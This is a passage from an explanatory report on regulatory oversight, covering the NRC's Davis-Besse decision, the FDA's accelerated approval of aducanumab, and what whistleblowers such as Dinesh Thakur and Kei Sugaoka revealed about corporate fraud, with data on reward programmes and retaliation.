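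NRC staff still weren't convinced. The photographs were poor, and all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. According to the inspector general's 2002 report, reproduced in Arora's *Davis-Besse* (2013), on November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down, and an NRC manager then called FirstEnergy's president to ask what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

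On November 28, NRC staff voted on whether to accept the offer, and three of them wanted to go ahead with the shutdown order. They then voted on whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before February 16, and all agreed that it wasn't. The NRC dropped the order.

### The risk estimate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The NRC had estimated the added risk in four steps:

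- The chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss-of-coolant accident was 0.02 a year, or 1 in 50.
- FirstEnergy put the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 0.0027, or about 1 in 370.
- Multiplying these gave an added risk of core damage of 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.
- For the seven weeks after December 31, the NRC put the added risk at about 1 in 200,000.

This would have roughly doubled the plant's existing risk of core damage. NRC guidance normally ruled out a licensee's request for a permanent plant change if it added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and the estimate was over five times that limit. The guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. NRC officials replied that the extra time was short and that they had accepted greater risks at other plants.

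GAO's consultants, three nuclear engineering professors, thought the true risk was higher still. The calculation left out corrosion of the lid and cracks running along a nozzle. Such cracks are less likely to break the nozzle, but they can leak acid. The NRC also hadn't calculated a margin of error, which the consultants thought would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable.

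It's not clear how much the estimate mattered. Some officials told GAO they had largely relied on it, and another reported ignoring it. The NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and didn't give its reasons in writing for a year.

### The hole in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. On March 5, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when their machine unexpectedly twisted and they found the nozzle leaning against its neighbor, the NRC (2002) reported. Leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge.

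In 2004 the NRC estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. FirstEnergy had originally wanted to run it for another six weeks.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, a record for the US nuclear industry at the time, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The company then agreed to pay another $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a former contractor. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more than the penalties, about $640 million.

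### Did the owner's costs influence the NRC?

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had let the plant keep running largely because of "a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told NRC officials what an early shutdown would cost. The head of the NRC's reactor office told investigators that staff should take costs into account as long as the plant stayed safe. The inspector general also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant down, even though the only way to prove that nozzles were leaking was to shut the plant down and look.

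In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners. He argued that safety came first and that the staff had unanimously agreed that waiting raised no significant safety concern. He added that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if the licensee could justify it, that the cracks found in February were within the range the staff had predicted, and that nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. Meserve accepted that the NRC should have recorded its reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's offer better. The operator supposed to be dedicated to emergency cooling turned out to have other duties.

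Meserve was right about the cracks, but the unanimous vote is weaker support than he suggested. The staff agreed that an accident was unlikely, but the draft order had required FirstEnergy to show "reasonable assurance" that the nozzles had no significant defects. Cost affected the timetable, because staff chose the December 31 deadline partly to spare plants unnecessary expense. It is harder to say whether cost also led them to accept weaker evidence of safety. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute that charge.

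### Missing and unused information

| | What the NRC didn't have | What it had but didn't use |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | The 1993 analysis | Its own list of conditions, and a report showing that the plant was still using the old method |
| Davis-Besse | An honest account of past inspections | Leak measurements, reports of rust, and research on boric acid |

FirstEnergy's lies in its letters from late 2001 help explain why the NRC let the plant run for seven more weeks. But the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the letters can't explain why the NRC missed it before then. FirstEnergy's earlier records did mislead inspectors by wrongly showing that workers had cleaned all the boric acid off the lid in 2000.

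NRC inspectors had other clues. Unexplained leakage from the reactor's cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after FirstEnergy fixed a faulty valve in 1999. Plant staff cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times in less than three years, though they had seldom needed to before, and rust collected in the air filters. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC resident inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant.

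The leakage was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so inspectors didn't treat it as urgent. The crack that caused the hole probably leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC had warned the industry about boric acid corrosion in 1988, but the inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 didn't know about the warnings. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it paid less attention to the plant.

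Starting in 2000, the NRC limited its inspection reports to problems that were more than minor, and the leaks stopped appearing in them. The higher threshold that the commissioners approved in 2026 could hide early signs of trouble in the same way.

### What the NRC changed

After Maine Yankee, an NRC task group recommended more inspections of how companies use safety codes, and more checks that they meet the conditions of approval. The NRC also wrote new standards for reviewing power increases, which cover any changes to the codes used to support them. But in 2008 the NRC acknowledged that its routine inspections still didn't normally focus on safety codes.

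The NRC was also slow to start following up on promises. In 1999, three years after the inspector general's report on Maine Yankee, the NRC cited Davis-Besse because boric acid had corroded some bolts on a valve. FirstEnergy promised to improve its corrosion programme. NRC inspectors approved the plan but never went back to check whether FirstEnergy had taken the remaining steps.

After the hole in the lid was discovered, the NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion. It also revised its guidance on checking that licensees keep their commitments. A second report by the inspector general criticized communication within the agency, and Collins (2004) agreed in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* that the NRC's programmes needed to improve. GAO counted 21 of the 51 recommendations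 from the NRC's own review as complete by March 2004. GAO also wanted specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, but the NRC said its existing guidance was enough.

The NRC also strengthened its inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems, telling inspectors to look back over five years for recurring faults. The commissioners scaled back this team inspection in 2026.

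## Why was aducanumab approved over expert objections?

Unlike the NRC staff at Davis-Besse, the FDA statisticians who reviewed the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab clearly saw the main problem, which was that one of two matching trials had failed. The FDA's outside advisers agreed with them. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021 because senior officials believed the successful trial and found a legal route that didn't require them to settle which trial was right.

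### What advisory committees do

The FDA can consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, before it decides on a drug. Most members are doctors, statisticians and other scientists from universities and hospitals. A consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative usually join them. Members read briefing documents from the sponsor and the FDA, hear both present their cases in public, and vote on questions the FDA has written. Members of the public can also speak. Most of these speakers support approval, and nearly half of those who spoke from 2015 to 2023 were patients or relatives, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*.

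Advisory committee votes don't bind the FDA, but it usually follows them. Daval and colleagues examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) and found that the FDA's action matched the vote 88% of the time. RAPS reported that the FDA more often approved a drug after a negative vote than rejected one after a positive vote. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which studied earlier years, found that the FDA was more cautious than its committees when they disagreed. The two findings may be compatible, because the later study followed the FDA's decisions until November 2022, so a drug that the FDA first rejected, then approved years later on better data, could count as an approval after a negative vote.

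The FDA has also consulted advisory committees less often. Committees reviewed 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022).

### Two trials with different results

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms clumps called plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Many researchers think amyloid drives the disease, but several earlier drugs that targeted amyloid had failed in trials.

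In 2015 Biogen began two trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. Clinicians scored each patient from 0 to 3 in six areas, such as memory and personal care (*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*). The total ranged from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning worse impairment. The main outcome was how much the total rose over 78 weeks.

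Biogen had planned a futility analysis, a check partway through on whether the trials still had a reasonable chance of success. It used data from about the first half of the patients and predicted failure, so Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019. But the calculation had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials. When Biogen analyzed all the data collected up to that point, the high dose had succeeded in one trial and failed in the other. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the results:

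| Trial | Difference from placebo, high dose | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 302 (EMERGE) | −0.39 points (22% less decline) | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 |
| Study 301 (ENGAGE) | +0.03 points (2% more decline) | −0.26 to 0.33 | 0.833 |

In Study 302, patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35. The low dose had no statistically significant effect in either trial.

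If the drug worked equally well in both trials, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed 0.42 points about one time in 20. This is a rough estimate based on the confidence intervals, which imply a standard error of about 0.15 points for each result and therefore √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21, for the difference. The average of the two results is a benefit of 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.09. Together, the trials are weak evidence of a small benefit but don't establish one.

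### Biogen's explanation and the statistician's reply

Biogen blamed the trials' partly conflicting results on two features of Study 301, according to *Investigating Partially Discordant Results in Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab* (Mallinckrodt, Tian and colleagues, 2023). One was that, by chance, the study's high-dose group included nine patients who declined very fast, while every other group in the two trials had four or five.

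The other was the dose. About two-thirds of the patients carried a gene variant, ApoE ε4, that makes brain swelling from the drug more likely. Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while other patients could receive 10. It later raised the carriers' limit to 10. Study 301 had started earlier, so fewer of its patients benefited from the change. According to *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease*, 22% reached full dosing in Study 301, compared with 29% in Study 302.

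When Biogen left out the first 800 patients to enrol in each trial, most of whom had started under the old limits, the high dose appeared to slow decline by 29% in Study 301 and 24% in Study 302. But eight of the nine fast decliners in Study 301's high-dose group were among the patients left out, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the dose from chance. Biogen also chose these analyses after the trials had ended, a limitation that Mallinckrodt and colleagues acknowledge.

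Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, recommended against approval for reasons set out in Dunn (2021), the FDA's summary of its decision. If Study 301 had failed because patients received too few full doses, those without the gene variant should have done best, since their target had been 10 milligrams from the start, but they seemed to benefit less than the carriers. In Study 301, the low dose also did slightly better than the high dose. In Study 302, patients on placebo declined faster after the dosing change, which might have made the drug look effective. Massie argued that only the analyses planned in advance were valid, and these gave one success and one failure.

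His objections considerably weaken the dosing explanation, although he also relied on some unplanned comparisons. The patients who declined fast don't explain much of the difference between the trials either. Removing them from both arms of Study 301 changed the result from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better, still far short of the 22% in Study 302.

Other FDA reviewers disagreed with Massie. Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, called Study 302 exceptionally persuasive because patients also did better on several other measures of memory and daily life. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who study how a drug's dose relates to its effects, ran simulations and concluded that an ineffective drug would almost never produce such a pattern. The statisticians replied that the pharmacologists had redefined a false positive after the results were known, which made one look less likely than it was.

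Brain swelling was another problem, because patients or doctors who knew about it could guess who was on the drug. Scans showed swelling in 35% of patients on the high dose and 3% on placebo. But when FDA reviewers excluded ratings made after a scan had shown swelling or small bleeds, the apparent benefit in Study 302 rose from 22% to 33%. This is fairly good evidence that guessing did not create the result.

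### A year of working together

At a conference in May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research spoke to Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyze the data together.

Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees later spent 18 months investigating the approval. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen from July 2019 to July 2020. They found no official record of at least 66 of the calls and exchanges. Biogen, not the FDA, kept the working group's minutes.

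FDA statisticians were at first included in the working group, and in September 2019 Massie told colleagues that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. From about October, the neurology staff stopped inviting the statisticians to the group, although they still attended formal meetings. According to an internal FDA review, which the House committees published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the neurology staff thought the later analyses needed expertise in drug dosing more than in statistics. That reason is weak because the group was searching a failed trial for patients who had done well, and a statistician's caution is most useful in that kind of search.

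The FDA and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. The FDA had used joint documents only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office told the internal reviewers that it would hesitate to use one if FDA staff disagreed. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into Biogen's section. The statisticians had two or three days to comment on the draft. Massie's review appeared as the last appendix, starting on page 246.

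### The committee's votes

The committee met on November 6, 2020. Its 11 voting members answered four questions, shortened here:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
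| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The opening question favored Biogen by asking members to ignore the failed trial, but only one voted yes. Massie told the meeting there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The joint document had put his objections at the back, but members still read them. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reported that they kept returning to his review.

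### The switch to accelerated approval

In March and April 2021, a council of senior FDA officials discussed aducanumab. Most members thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended a third trial. One worried that if the FDA approved a useless drug, millions of patients might take it. Another suggested accelerated approval, but the council didn't discuss the idea further because nobody had presented it as an option.

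Accelerated approval relies on an indirect measure called a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the benefit patients care about. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. Clearing plaques, for instance, might do little good if the damage to the brain has already happened.

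For aducanumab, the surrogate was the amount of amyloid plaque on brain scans. Few people doubted that the drug removed plaque, since it had done so in all three trials. But the law requires that an effect on a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and FDA guidance from 2018 stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on plaque met this standard. At the November meeting, Dunn had told the advisory committee that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

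Less than three weeks after the council's last meeting, Dunn's office proposed accelerated approval to Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre. She supported it, as did several other senior officials. Sylva Collins, who ran the FDA's statistics office, dissented, saying the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on June 7 without consulting the advisory committee about accelerated approval, and gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a confirmatory trial.

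Three committee members resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

### The FDA's defense

On the day of the approval, Dunn told the committee's chair that the FDA had listened to the committee's concerns (*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, 2021). He argued that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases where some uncertainty about a drug's benefit remains. Patients had told the FDA that they would accept that uncertainty.

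The FDA's summary sets out the scientific case for approval. FDA staff compared average results across patient groups in the three trials and found that groups that lost more plaque also tended to decline less. Data from six other antibody programmes showed a similar pattern. Two of those antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, were not yet FDA-approved, and Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* called the FDA's use of their data unusual.

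The high-dose group in Study 301 was the one exception to the pattern within the aducanumab trials, and a major one. Those patients lost plaque but declined as fast as patients on placebo. Massie also found no convincing link between plaque and decline in individual patients. The pharmacologists objected that such comparisons can mislead, because patients who lose more plaque may differ in other ways. This is fair, but it leaves the FDA relying on a small number of group averages, one of which contradicted its argument.

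The FDA usually considers accelerated approval when a surrogate can be measured years before the clinical outcome. Aducanumab's clinical results were already available, and they conflicted. The summary acknowledges that using a surrogate to rescue a failed trial is typically inappropriate, but argues that aducanumab was different because Study 302 had shown a benefit. That argument still depended on the trial that the committee had refused to accept as the main evidence.

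The FDA also told the House investigators that some of the data on other antibodies had come out after the November meeting. Officials can reasonably change their minds when new evidence arrives, but the new data were also a good reason to ask the committee again.

### The internal review and the House report

The internal FDA review, dated a week before the approval, and the House report of December 2022 agree on most of the facts. Both describe the FDA's collaboration with Biogen as unusual, the records as incomplete and the joint document as a mistake. They disagree about whether working so closely was justified. The internal reviewers thought it was, because patients badly needed a treatment and Dunn believed Study 302 might be "a home run". The House investigators replied that the FDA had agreed to the collaboration before anyone had done the analysis needed to support that view.

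The internal reviewers also found that the dispute between neurologists and statisticians had reached senior managers too late. They recommended that the FDA use joint documents only when its staff agree, and keep better records. In August 2022 the FDA told the House investigators that it was still putting these recommendations into practice.

It is hard to prove that the collaboration changed the decision. At the start, FDA staff listed five possible outcomes, including that the drug didn't work and that Biogen needed to run another trial. But by October 2019, before Biogen had applied, they were leaning toward full approval. People who have spent a year helping to build a case will struggle to judge it impartially. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) proposed that staff who work this closely with a sponsor before it applies take no part in the review. New reviewers would need time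 to learn complicated data, but for a case this unusual the delay would probably have been worth it.

### What happened to the drug

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. The FDA's original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had included only people in the early stages. The agency narrowed the label a month later. Several large hospitals declined to give the drug. Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021, after once estimating that yearly sales could reach $18 billion.

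In April 2022, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month and soon cut most of its sales operation. In January 2024 it announced that it would give up the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not establish whether aducanumab works.

Trials of later drugs have given some support to the FDA's view of amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people, patients on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo over 18 months, on the same scale (p < 0.001). That is close to the 0.39-point difference in Study 302, which makes it more plausible that aducanumab had a real effect. The FDA gave lecanemab ordinary approval in 2023. Donanemab also slowed decline in a large trial.

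But these results don't show that the FDA had enough evidence in 2021. Gantenerumab, another antibody against amyloid, failed in two large trials in 2022, possibly because it removed less plaque than its maker, Roche, had expected. So a drug that acts on amyloid can still fail to help patients. Lecanemab's success also came from a completed trial that measured patients' decline directly, which is what most of the FDA's own council had wanted from Biogen.

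### Eteplirsen and Elevidys

Senior FDA officials have also overruled reviewers on drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, approved eteplirsen despite objections from the advisory committee and her own reviewers. The main trial had only 12 patients, and the surrogate endpoint was a very small increase in dystrophin, the muscle protein people with Duchenne lack.

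Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, had backed accelerated approval for aducanumab. In 2023 he overruled reviewers to approve the gene therapy Elevidys, though this time the advisory committee had narrowly supported approval. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in 2024 Marks overruled reviewers again and let many more patients receive the treatment. In 2025, after patients had died of liver failure, the FDA restricted it to patients who can still walk.

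In the Duchenne cases, a single official rejected the review team's advice. With aducanumab, the reviewers were divided, and senior officials sided with the clinical staff against the statisticians. All three drugs were for terrible diseases with few treatments, and in each case the official in charge put more weight on the harm of withholding a drug that might work.

### Advisory committees since 2025

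The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings on drugs in 2025, down from an average of 12 a year between 2021 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It went against the committee's vote in three of the seven cases (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven meetings are too few to show that the FDA has become more willing to overrule its advisers, because three or more disagreements would happen about 9% of the time even at the old rate.

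In April 2025 Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the agency would limit drug company employees' membership on the committees. Since industry representatives don't vote, this is unlikely to change many results. The drop in the number of meetings matters more. The public learned of Massie's objections to aducanumab seven months before its approval because the FDA held a meeting on the drug.

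## What do whistleblowers reveal that document review misses?

Documents show a regulator only what a company recorded and chose to hand over. An employee may also know about a failed test or a report that managers shelved. Employees can say whether managers knew a record was false, which is hard to prove from documents because a falsified date looks the same as a mistaken one. They can also tell inspectors where to look. At Maine Yankee, the NRC had missed an unfinished safety analysis for years, but a team needed only four days at the contractor's offices after an anonymous letter pointed to it.

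### Ranbaxy

In 2004 Ranbaxy was India's largest drug company and sold generic drugs around the world. The World Health Organization had found problems at a laboratory that tested some of Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. The company's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur, who managed its research information, to find out how widespread the problems were.

According to Katherine Eban's 2013 Fortune article, *Dirty Medicine*, Thakur's team compared the data in the company's applications with its own records, country by country. Kumar then told a board committee that Ranbaxy had fabricated some of the data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He resigned soon afterwards, and Thakur left in 2005. At that point, Ranbaxy had an analysis of its own fraud that no regulator knew about.

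In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. FDA inspectors visited the company's plant at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in early 2006. In 2007 federal agents searched its New Jersey offices.

Part of the case concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. A company keeps samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary later admitted that the company had run some tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It had also run some tests on the same day, or within a few days, when they should have been months apart. Before testing, it had kept samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods. Cold slows decay, so those samples could have decayed less than drugs stored in a patient's home.

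A reviewer reading Ranbaxy's reports would have seen an ordinary series of dates and results. Somebody had to compare those dates with the laboratory's records to find the fraud, and the FDA had little reason to do that before Thakur wrote to it.

The FDA still took three years to act on a large scale. In September 2008 it blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs, although it said it had no evidence that the company had shipped defective products. In 2009 it applied its Application Integrity Policy to the Paonta Sahib plant. The American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48.6 million.

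### Who pays whistleblowers

The FDA does not pay awards to whistleblowers. Thakur was paid under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for cheating the government. The law applies to drug makers because government health programmes buy their drugs. The whistleblower files the suit in secret so the Justice Department can investigate before the company finds out. The department then either takes over the case or leaves the whistleblower to pursue it alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

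These suits offer little help when drug review most needs it, before a drug goes on sale. If a sponsor fakes a trial at that stage, the government has usually paid nothing for the drug, so an employee who exposes the fraud has no money to recover. An employee of a publicly traded sponsor could still go to the SEC if the company had misled investors about the trial.

The SEC pays for tips that lead to successful enforcement. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. The SEC presumes the award should be 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower. The presumption covers collections of up to about $16.7 million.

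The NRC does not pay whistleblowers. Anyone can bring it an allegation, and its staff try to keep the person's identity secret while they check the claim. Federal law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate. A worker who suffers retaliation can ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay, and the NRC can separately penalize the company.

| | SEC | False Claims Act | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
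| Subject | Violations of securities law, including false accounts | False claims for government money | Safety problems and wrongdoing at licensees and suppliers |
| Reward | 10% to 30% of sanctions collected | Usually 15% to 30% of the money recovered | None |
| Latest count of reports | About 27,000 tips (fiscal 2025) | 1,297 suits (fiscal 2025) | 261 allegations (2024) |
| Latest results | 65 awards worth over $158 million (fiscal 2026) | $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments (fiscal 2025) | 18% of reactor allegations substantiated (2024) |

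The SEC's tip count comes from its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and its award figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The other counts come from the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* and the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*.

SEC payments to whistleblowers vary a lot from year to year. The total was $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026), and $60 million in 2025. The number of awards hardly changed, at 47 and then 48, so the total fell because the awards were smaller. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported. But the SEC made 65 awards over the full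 year, which contradicts the conclusion that Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026) drew from those denials, that the administration had effectively shut the programme down.

Future awards may still shrink, because they depend on sanctions. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline. A whistleblower can also help a great deal and receive nothing. In one case from 2025, an insider explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The SEC approved an award but had not collected any money to pay it with.

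In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, proposed copying the SEC's 30% presumption, according to Cohen Milstein's *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations* (2026). The False Claims Act faces a more serious threat, because defendants argue that the Constitution does not let private people sue on the government's behalf. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court rejected one version of this argument on September 1, 2026, but sent others back to a lower court. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that two other appeals courts have similar cases before them. If the defendants win, the government could still sue drug makers itself, but people like Thakur would lose their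 main financial reason to come forward.

### Who exposes large frauds

The best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010). They started with shareholder lawsuits against US companies with more than $750 million in assets and removed the weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own management or board.

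| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than auditors or the SEC, the two groups with a legal duty to look. Employees' real share may be higher, since an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist who then got the credit. Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by the fact that an employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to search for it.

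Auditors also see inside the company, but they had poor incentives to speak. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. Having a duty to detect fraud also seems to matter. After a 2002 standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting it, their share of cases rose from 6% to 24%, although Enron's collapse and the new laws that followed may have contributed.

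The study covers only frauds that were detected, so it can't show who would find the rest. It also leaves out problems that companies caught and fixed early, so it probably understates how much internal checks achieve. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so some may have been serious mistakes rather than fraud.

Whistleblowers also seem to affect what happens after a fraud comes to light. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) compared US cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with one had larger penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators started proceedings sooner. These results are consistent with insiders supplying proof of intent. But employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier punishment anyway, so whistleblowers probably don't account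 for the whole difference.

### Tokyo Electric

Kei Sugaoka inspected equipment for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which Tokyo Electric Power owned. In 1989 he found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. He later said that Tokyo Electric had wanted the cracks edited out of the inspection video.

In 2000, after leaving General Electric, Sugaoka wrote to the Japanese government. Although a new law was supposed to protect nuclear whistleblowers, officials gave his identity to Tokyo Electric and left the company to investigate itself. Onishi and Belson reported in the New York Times in 2011 that this effectively shut him out of the industry. Tokyo Electric kept running its reactors for another two years while denying or playing down the problem.

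General Electric eventually supplied records that supported Sugaoka's account. In August 2002 the regulator announced that it suspected Tokyo Electric of falsifying records in 29 cases at its three nuclear plants. Some cases involved cracks in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround reactor fuel. These cracks were more serious than a damaged dryer. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned. Investigators then found that the company had also pumped air into a reactor's containment to hide a leak during a test. By April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were out of service for inspections and repairs.

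Most of the false records came from the company's voluntary inspections, which the regulator did not routinely review, so reading official submissions more closely would have helped little. The regulator had a witness who knew which part had cracked and when, and it could have sent its own inspectors with that information. Instead, it gave his name to the company, which alerted the company and gave other workers in the industry a reason to stay silent.

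American officials have made milder versions of the same mistake. In *Annual Report of the Allegation Advisor*, which Poslusny (1996) sent to a nuclear company, the NRC acknowledged that its staff had accidentally released the identities of people who made allegations. This happened several times in the previous year, even though an NRC team had recently made 47 recommendations for protecting such people better.

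### Retaliation

Legal protection often fails to prevent retaliation. In the Dyck study, 82% of the employees who gave their names (about 14 of 17) said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. At least a third of the employees who exposed frauds stayed anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led more employees to come forward, although their data covered only about the first two years of those protections.

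The numbers are small and rely on the employees' own accounts. But people who expected the worst treatment probably never spoke up, so the true risk could be greater than the study suggests.

The NRC's figures show how hard it is to get a remedy. In 2024, 41% of the retaliation complaints from reactor workers contained enough initial evidence to justify looking further. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of that year's complaints, though most of those that warranted an investigation were still open. Of the complaints that passed the initial test and had been closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. Some of these workers may have reached a private agreement or found another job, but others may have given up.

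Financial rewards can partly make up for the risk of reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers. Health care may differ in other ways, for example because many nurses and billing clerks see the records that a false claim depends on. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

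### Weak tips

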